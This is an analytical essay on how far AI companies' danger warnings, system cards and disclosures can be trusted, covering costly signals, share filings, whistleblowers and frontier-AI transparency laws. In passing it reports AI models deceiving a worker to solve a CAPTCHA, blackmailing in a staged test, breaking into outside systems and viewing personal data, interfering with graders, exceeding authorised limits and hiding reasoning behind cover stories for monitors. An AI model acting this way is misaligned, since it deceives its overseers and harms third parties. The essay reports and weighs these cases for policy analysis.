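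One example is a well-known story from the system card for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model gets a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine objects that the card leaves out the prompts and interventions from the humans running the test. The complaint is fair, and it shows how an admission can also serve as advertising. Leaving out the human help makes the model look both more deceptive and more capable than it was.

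Restricting access can also make a product more attractive, because people tend to want what few can have. In April, Altman suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in a small group's hands, and said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. By September, OpenAI was limiting access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. The danger may have become harder to dismiss, or OpenAI may have noticed that restricting access worked well as marketing. Anyone who accepted Altman's argument has to apply it to OpenAI too.

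Critics also suspect that AI companies want regulation that only they can afford. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour them as the dominant firms. Suppose a new law requires safety tests that cost $50 million a year. The tests would take about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, according to thezvi, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million couldn't pay for them.

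Whether a company's warnings could help it keep small rivals out of the market depends on the rules it asks for. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a safety bill, proposed by Anthropic, that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. That threshold would probably exempt most small firms, so the bill would be a poor way to keep them out. It may still suit Anthropic, because it would also spare large firms new duties over lesser harms.

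Public fear is also hard to control once a company has encouraged it. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, a senator accused AI companies of racing to build a "death machine", and a congressman renewed his push for a kill switch. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes companies in "full panic" that both parties might rush to slow or stop AI. Tom's Hardware mentions a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops superintelligence. A company that wanted only a convenient licensing scheme would take a considerable risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone.

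### What happened with GPT-2

Critics of these warnings often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a small version at first. *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Many researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. In August, two graduate students published a copy of the full-sized model that they had trained themselves. OpenAI released the original in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so some people saw Mythos Preview as a repeat of GPT-2.

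The episode shows that a developer can withhold a model over a danger that doesn't materialise. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI invented the danger. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, called its decision an experiment, and gradually released larger versions as it learned more. But it still stood to gain from publicity, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July.

GPT-2 is also an imperfect guide to the warnings of 2026. OpenAI's warning in 2019 was a forecast of how other people would misuse a fluent text generator. Anthropic's main claim about Mythos Preview concerned what the model had already done in tests, some of which outsiders could repeat. The comparison with GPT-2 is much closer when a company forecasts misuse or what a future model might do.

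### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a pedestrian who tells a driver that the bridge ahead is closed has no reason to lie. But if the speaker gains whenever the listener believes the statement, true or not, the listener learns little from it. A costly signal is a statement or act that would require too great a sacrifice from a speaker who did not mean it.

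Suppose a company is considering some act that would show its model to be dangerous, such as delaying a release. Let *b* be what the company gains if the public believes in the danger, *c* the cost of the act, and *h* the harm to the company that the act would prevent if the danger is real. A company with a harmless model gains from the act only if *b* > *c*. A company with a dangerous model gains if *b* + *h* > *c*. The act therefore separates the two companies only when

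*b* < *c* < *b* + *h*.

Suppose the publicity is worth $50 million and the harm would cost $300 million. Both companies will publish an essay that costs $1 million. A delay that costs $200 million makes sense only for the company with the dangerous model, and neither company will choose a delay that costs $400 million.

The last case is relevant to the common objection that companies would stop building AI if they really believed their warnings. A company that would lose more by stopping than it stands to save may carry on even if it believes them. The harm *h* includes only what the company itself would suffer or cares about, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. So a company's failure to stop is only weak evidence that it is insincere, and little reason to think the danger is small.

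A costly signal is evidence of what the speaker believes, and that belief may be wrong. A company that gives up $200 million because of a danger it reports is probably sincere, but it may have misread its own tests.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They describe several ways to make a signal costly. A company can tie its hands with a public promise, spend money at the start that it can't recover, take on costs that fall due over several years, or pay costs up front that it may later recoup. A promise binds a company only if breaking it would hurt the company, and Anthropic has since moved away from its commitment to reduce its own models' risk regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company,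 which would be a cost spread over years.

The study treats the GPT-4 system card as a costly signal, because OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by listing the model's faults. Quanta Magazine treats the same card as advertising. Both views are reasonable, because the card contains passages that support each. A list of ways to make the model produce harmful text mostly helps OpenAI's critics, whereas the CAPTCHA story also makes GPT-4 look clever. The study also counts Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model, while ChatGPT took over the market, as a costly signal of restraint. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board when the study came out, so praising a rival was somewhat against her interest.

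### What the warnings have cost

The table ranks the main kinds of warning roughly by how much the speaker stands to lose by giving them, from least to most. The last column gives a judgement about what a speaker with no real danger to report would do.

| Warning | Cost to the speaker | Probable conduct without a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and interviews | Embarrassment if a prediction fails | Might well say the same |
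| Admissions in system cards | Bad press and ammunition for critics | Would describe impressive abilities, but not lying or rule-breaking |
| Restricted release | Lost sales, less any gain in prestige | Might restrict access for a while |
| Paused training | Delay, and perhaps idle computers | Would carry on, unless a scandal made a pause look prudent |
| Shelved release | Lost sales and lost ground to rivals | Would release the model |
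| Resignation | Salary, shares and position | Would stay |

Developers risk more by publishing some warnings than others. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, Boston 25 News reports. By September 2027, people will be able to say whether he was too alarmist, which they couldn't do if he had only warned that AI might be dangerous one day. Until then, he loses nothing by having made the prediction. He also called for the industry to slow down, but according to thezvi, Anthropic makes clear in its share filing that it won't do so alone. This refusal is weak evidence about whether Anthropic is sincere, because it would probably refuse either way, since slowing down alone might just hand the lead to a rival.

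Withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales, but perhaps fewer than it seems. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledged underestimating how much computing power it would need. A company short of computing power may be unable to serve everyone who wants its largest model anyway, in which case it loses fewer sales by restricting access and still gains the prestige.

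Pauses are harder to explain as publicity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. After another incident on 20 September, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Anthropic suspended some evaluations and some of its riskier training after its own models broke into outside systems. A spokesperson said the company had also delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

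A complete standstill would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion every two weeks, judging by its cloud computing contracts. The company owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of these agreements. The actual pauses cost far less because they covered only some of the companies' work, and a company can use the idle computers to serve paying customers. They also followed incidents that had alarmed Washington, when a pause had some value as a show of responsibility. An open-ended pause is more convincing than a two-week one because the company can't know in advance how much it will lose.

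The strongest case of a costly admission is probably GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Without a real problem, OpenAI would almost certainly have sold the model. The fault is also unflattering, since businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its authority. The decision is good evidence of a serious fault, but it doesn't show that OpenAI feared a catastrophe, because a model that ignores its limits is a bad product and a legal liability even if it threatens nobody's life.

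Anthropic put its business at risk in a different way in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused terms that would let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the fight could make customers delay or abandon purchases, according to Nolan. A company that cared only about sales would probably have accepted the terms. The dispute is evidence that Anthropic means what it says about how people should use its models, but not that the models are as dangerous as it claims.

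### The share filing

Anthropic's October 2026 filing is harder to classify as a costly admission or as advertising. Risk factors take up 93 pages, or 28% of the document, compared with 38 pages, or at most 15%, in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic's warning of "existential risks to humanity" has no obvious precedent in a share offering.

The length of the risk section is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. In Mills's comparison of several technology companies' filings, Anthropic used 69,800 words on risk and Meta 15,600, but the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, and it has no comparable reason to worry about human extinction. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted by CBS News, says that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Lawyers also prefer to list too many risks because omitting one could lead to a lawsuit.

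Most of those 93 pages cover competitors, staff, regulation and the supply of computers, and Anthropic would have written them even if its models were harmless. The line on existential risk was also hard to leave out of a document for investors, given what the company's leaders had already said. Nolan reports that Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing is therefore mostly a legal consequence of earlier warnings and shouldn't count as a separate one.

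thezvi has the opposite complaint. He thinks that the filing plays the danger down, because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. The wording supports him. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports the filing's statement that such concerns have been raised "within our organization" and by outsiders such as researchers and regulators. Investors learn from this that some people are worried, but not that the chief executive is one of them or what odds he gives.

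It is similarly unclear what the filing says about blackmail. According to Mills, Anthropic tells investors that AI models, including its own, have already behaved in ways that resemble blackmail. IBTimes UK reads the filing as a warning about future systems and says it makes no such claim about Claude today. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a staged test. If IBTimes UK is right, the company gave investors a milder account than it gave readers of its research.

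The State of AI describes the bind Anthropic's lawyers were in. If Anthropic used its own staff's words in the filing, it would give every plaintiff's lawyer and hostile senator a signed admission that its main product might be catastrophically dangerous. If it said much less, one of its senior researchers would be contradicting the filing in public. A vague sentence that attributes the concern to unnamed people is a natural compromise.

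The list of risks can therefore be both boilerplate and understated. It is long because lawyers are cautious, and it describes the largest risk mildly because Anthropic wants to look like a suitable investment for ordinary investors. Neither fits well with the idea that danger is Anthropic's main advertisement. However, the founders open their letter to shareholders by saying that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and Boston 25 News suggests that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

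Warning of extinction in a prospectus may also cost a company less than many other disclosures. thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor can't escape that outcome by buying something else, so the risk gives her little reason to pay less for the shares. Anthropic's executives also have less to fear from disappointed shareholders than executives at most companies, because its co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

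The specific admissions are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly, so the models were connected to the internet although their instructions indicated they were not. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed settings and looked at an individual's personal information. The people affected can contradict Anthropic if any of this is wrong. However, the company had already announced breaches at three organisations in July, so it admitted less in October than the filing might suggest.

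Anthropic also concedes that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, and that AI models, including its own, have been involved in attempts to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them. Such interference could make safety test results too favourable. Anthropic's August risk report listed a related limitation, that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". But Anthropic also argued there that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. This doesn't contradict the filing, because the report is about particular models and the filing is mostly about AI in general. The report has to justify continuing to use the models, while the filing protects the company if something goes wrong. A concession that appears in both, such as the doubt about how well tests can measure alignment, is therefore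 more believable than one that serves the purpose of only one document.

### Employees as witnesses

Employees don't always share their company's motives. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than they use in private.

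If Coxon is right, the simplest form of the advertising argument fails. A company that exaggerated a danger to sell its product would express more fear in public than in private, but Coxon describes more fear in private. His evidence on this point is second-hand, since he is reporting what colleagues told him, but he was better placed to hear them than the company's critics are.

Coxon also gave up shares in the company by leaving before they vested, NDTV reported. If he had not been sincerely afraid, he would probably have stayed to collect them. But his posts drew 142 million views, and that much attention is itself a reward, though he could hardly have counted on it. Axios describes him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is a short time to learn much about a company's most secret models. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote,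 but much weaker evidence that AI will kill people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This was not a large departure from Anthropic's position, because Amodei's own estimate starts at 10%. Hubinger's other admission was more damaging, and a company that sells itself on safety would not put it in an advertisement. According to Axios, he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

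Because Anthropic tolerates such remarks, its employees risk less by making them than they would at a company that fired people for them, so the remarks are a little less informative. But this tolerance also makes worried employees more likely to speak up, which is more useful to the public than a few dramatic departures.

Warnings from several people at the same company may not be independent. People who fear AI are more likely to apply to a company founded to make it safe, and once there they work and often socialize with people who share that fear. One of Hubinger's September posts, for example, quoted Amodei's essay on slowing the industry down. Another team leader at Anthropic, Samuel Marks, observed that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They may have seen more alarming evidence, but many of them also joined earlier, when the company was small and mainly attracted people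 who were already worried.

The largest group of witnesses appeared on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Mills also reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that some want the companies to stop training new ones.

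Mills names none of these sources. Anonymity protects employees who might lose their jobs, so it probably brought out statements that nobody would have made on the record. It also means that no named person will have to explain the mistake if the models turn out to be manageable. The sources included people outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves rather than only heard about them. Representative Greg Casar responded that the public should hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Testimony under their own names would be stronger evidence, particularly if it described what happened in specific tests.

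Warnings from many insiders are weaker evidence when their beliefs come from the same source. Suppose that one insider's alarm is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Twenty-four independent insiders would then multiply the odds of danger by 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million. If they are all repeating the same office consensus, they multiply the odds by only 2, and if they rely on four separate sets of test results, by 16. Outsiders don't know which case is closest to the truth, but a headline that counts sources encourages readers to assume that the sources are independent.

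Some signs suggest that the sources weren't simply repeating one another. They disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. Several also accused their own executives of being out of touch or feared that they would put profit before safety, which isn't a message a marketing department would plant. IBTimes UK mentions the commentator Andrew Curran, who noticed attitudes begin to shift in June among people he knows at the companies and attributed the change to what they had seen in internal tests. His impression is anecdotal, but a long-standing workplace culture can't easily explain a sudden change of mood.

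The companies' replies do little to settle the question. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even if that hurts the company. Neither denied the substance in the remarks that Mills quotes, but a company that profited from looking dangerous wouldn't deny it either. Before the market opened that day, Anthropic's shares traded below their original sale price for the first time. If the report caused the drop, shareholders, including employees, lost money because of the warnings. But shares fall for many reasons, and one morning's price isn't enough to identify the cause.

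### What a motive can show

When developers have a motive to warn of danger, false warnings become more common, so each warning is weaker evidence of danger. But the motive gives a company with a dangerous model no reason to keep quiet, so it doesn't by itself make a warning evidence of safety. Similarly, a roofer who reports a leak may want the work, which is a reason to get a second opinion but doesn't show that the roof is sound.

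The same caution applies to people who play the danger down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the employees' fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware, although he also said "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove to be unsafe. Nvidia sells the chips the models run on and would lose a great deal of business if its customers stopped training them. His financial interest doesn't prove him wrong either, but his reaction suggests that one of the people with the most to gain from the AI boom doesn't think fear is good for sales.

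Axios admits that vague warnings of catastrophe are "impossible to validate or appraise", but still thinks it reckless to ignore people who have seen models that the public hasn't. Newton (2026) similarly argues in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* that the companies are "lousy messengers" on safety, but that it would be foolish to ignore them. That is reasonable, but some warnings deserve more attention than others. OpenAI's decision to forgo selling a finished model should persuade a sceptic considerably more than an essay by either company's chief executive.

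## What lets outsiders check a self-report?

Outsiders who can check a developer's claim don't need to work out why the developer made it. To check it, they need a claim specific enough that evidence could contradict it, and access to that evidence.

### What a checkable report contains

The claim "Our model poses little risk to computer networks" is hard to check because it's unclear what result would contradict it. A developer could instead report that version 3.2 of its model, with its safeguards off, failed all ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, that each attempt had $10,000 worth of computing, and that a single success would have delayed the release. An outsider with the same model and simulation can repeat that test. A reader who has neither can still see how much the result proves. Ten failures rule out a model that reliably succeeds, but a model that succeeds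 a quarter of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time.

The second version gives the exact claim, the model version, the test, how hard the developer tried to bring out the ability, and the result that would have changed the conclusion. A full report would also list what the developer left out, such as tests it ran but didn't report.

Small errors in these details can mislead an outsider who tries to check a report. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that named the wrong model. It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". An outsider using the original setting would have got a lower score and might have accused the company of exaggerating.

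The effort behind a test matters most when the result is reassuring. Even a careless tester can show that a model is able to complete an attack, but the model's failure means little unless the tester tried hard to make it succeed.

Developers seldom state in advance what would change their minds. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Readers can see why the rating changed, but two careful people could look at the same incidents and rate the risk differently.

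### Simula's analysis of one card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examines how far outsiders could verify the card. Simula's researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documents and did not test the models.

Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. More money would solve the problem for results that required large computing budgets, but not for those that depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its proprietary methods, or settings that the public interface doesn't offer.

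*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes another obstacle for outsiders who ran their own tests of Fable 5. When a safeguard flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. In the interface most evaluators used, a flagged request got a refusal unless the evaluator had arranged for Opus 4.8 to take over.

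Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the safeguards block 20 of them. If Fable 5 solves 72 of the other 80, its score is 90% on the tasks it attempted and 72% if blocked tasks count as failures. If Opus 4.8 then solves 10 of the 20 blocked tasks, the combined score is 82%. All three figures are correct, so a report that gives only one without the scoring method is nearly useless for comparison.

Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported setbacks quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card reports tests by the UK's AISI that found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and at handling the risk of self-harm. The criticism is fair, though "seven times" is hard to interpret without the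 starting rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

Simula also criticises a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. A hidden safeguard like this undermines outside testing because testers unknowingly measure a weakened model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the card, the company replaced the hidden safeguard with one that switches to an Opus model, as Fable 5's other safeguards do.

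The other companies did no better overall. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and results that outsiders can't reproduce are common across the industry. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with rivals' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into the training data and inflate the scores. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

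### Who gets access, and who can publish

An outside check is only as independent as its terms. The table compares five arrangements.

| Who checks | Who pays | Who controls access | Who publishes | What the check can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as AISI | Taxpayers | The developer, by agreement | The institute, the developer or both | What the model does in the institute's tests |
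| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the agreement | The developer | Depends on the agreement | Internal use, unreleased models and training records |
| Auditor under Illinois law | The developer | The law grants access; the developer sets security conditions | The developer, with redactions | Whether the company followed the law and its own framework |
| State office that receives incident reports | Taxpayers | The developer, which has to notice the incident first | The state, in anonymised totals | Whether an incident report is plausible and complete |
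| Employee who speaks out | The employee, if it costs them their job | The developer, through the work it assigns | Often nobody, if the report goes to a regulator | Whether public statements match what staff know |

Government institutes such as AISI have produced much of the best outside evidence on what models can do. But AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and it matters who publishes the results. AISI itself published its main findings on Mythos Preview, whereas the sevenfold increase for Mythos 5 appeared in Anthropic's card, where Anthropic chose the headline.

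Outsiders who test a released model also learn little about how the company uses its models internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that models inside the companies often haven't gone through much safety testing and run without the usual safeguards. He suspects that published evaluations haven't been representative of where the models are used. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

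Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could see such internal use. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These promises are voluntary, and their value depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and can publish findings that the company dislikes. Evaluators who need the company's permission to return the next year have a reason to soften their criticism.

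Access to records isn't enough to check a self-report if there are too many to read. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI tools to review the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable". An embedded evaluator who relied on similar tools could miss serious misconduct despite having every record.

Employees already have access, but the law protects them only in some cases. In California, the strongest new protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The new provisions don't cover telling a journalist, which is what the sources who warned about unreleased models in November did. Legislators also dropped contractors from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. OpenAI's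 *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells contract workers to raise concerns with their own employer first, unless OpenAI staff are involved or there is an emergency.

### What the laws require

In 2025, the California Legislature passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results of those assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish these summaries in a system card.

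SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban covers warnings as well as reassurances, so a company would break the law by inventing a danger to make its model look powerful or by hiding a real one. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It applies to every developer of such models, but the act's fines apply only to large ones.

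Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers at least learn from this description that something is missing, which developers need not disclose in an ordinary system card. Developers must also keep the unredacted report for five years.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act requires a transparency report and bans false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The European Union's AI Act instead lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose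 models and, if those are insufficient, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| False statements | Banned, if material and about catastrophic risk | The same | The same | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission |
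| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours of having grounds to believe one occurred | Report without undue delay; within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the voluntary code |
| Outside check | Developer describes any third-party involvement | The same | Annual independent audit | Commission can test the model |

An early version of California's bill also required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final act does not require them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first in the United States to do so.

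Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

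The audit checks whether a company complied with the rules, not whether its models are dangerous. An auditor can establish that the company ran the assessments it promised and, because the rules ban false statements, that it described them accurately. A company could still pass by accurately reporting a weak test. An institute like AISI might expose the weakness by running a harder test, but it wouldn't learn whether the company had followed its own procedures.

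The incident rules also leave large gaps. In California and Illinois, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury, or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The other kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so whether it would qualify depends on how a regulator reads that last definition. The public may not learn about even a qualifying incident, because both states exempt the reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals.

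The White House accord of September 2026 overlaps with these laws but has no legal force. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If a company dismissed its auditor in 2028, it could be fined in Illinois, but under the accord it would risk only damage to its reputation.

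### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

Many incidents worth knowing about fall short of the legal definitions. Before publishing its own framework in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports. The company had just faced reports of more agents misbehaving on the public internet. It also claimed that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

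Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The teams decide whether the case is ready to disclose or needs a minor or larger investigation, and the deadline depends on that decision. Fried and Sabin report that the company may issue an early notice while it is still investigating, but that legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the teams have wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

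The framework favours disclosure even when it is unclear how significant an incident is, so it could reveal lapses that no state would require a company to report. But OpenAI makes every decision in the process, including the decision on the final appeal. If the company published how many cases staff had flagged and how many it had kept private, readers could at least tell whether it was disclosing most of them or only a few.

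### When candour costs more than silence

A developer that reports a fault can draw criticism that a rival avoids by never looking for the fault. After Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, headlines focused on the staged blackmail test. Goldman (2025) describes the backlash in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* and worries that it will make other companies less open. She notes that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. The backlash came too late to have caused either lapse, but it gave the companies little reason to improve.

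Suppose disclosing a fault would cost a company $20 million in bad press and lost sales. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone else will reveal the fault, which would cost it $100 million. The expected cost of silence is $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. The public then hears about faults mainly from unusually candid companies, and can infer very little about the others from a lack of bad news.

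US fines are too small to change this calculation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, after legislators cut it from $10 million, and Illinois's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the example, adding a $1 million fine raises the expected cost of silence from $10 million to $10.1 million. The EU can fine a developer 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's $35 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $1 billion, and even a 10% chance of paying it would make silence much more expensive than disclosure.

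Audits and whistleblower protections work by making discovery more likely. If the chance that someone reveals the fault rises from 10% to 30%, the expected cost of silence becomes $30 million, and the company should disclose the fault even without a fine.

Other rules make candour less risky for developers. The good-faith exception protects a developer from penalties for an honest warning that turns out to be wrong. Without it, developers would be safest publishing only what the law requires. Keeping incident reports confidential also spares the company bad press, but it leaves the public uninformed.

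Requiring the same disclosures from every developer also helps, because a company that reports a fault stands out less when its rivals have to report theirs. Illinois requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies and notice what one has left out.

A California rule may make reports vaguer. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than loose ones. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to show how its practices fit the California and EU rules, OpenAI (2026) writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle". An auditor would struggle to find a breach of that sentence. A promise to repeat a named test every three months would be easy to check but also easy to break, and the law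 doesn't require companies to be that specific.
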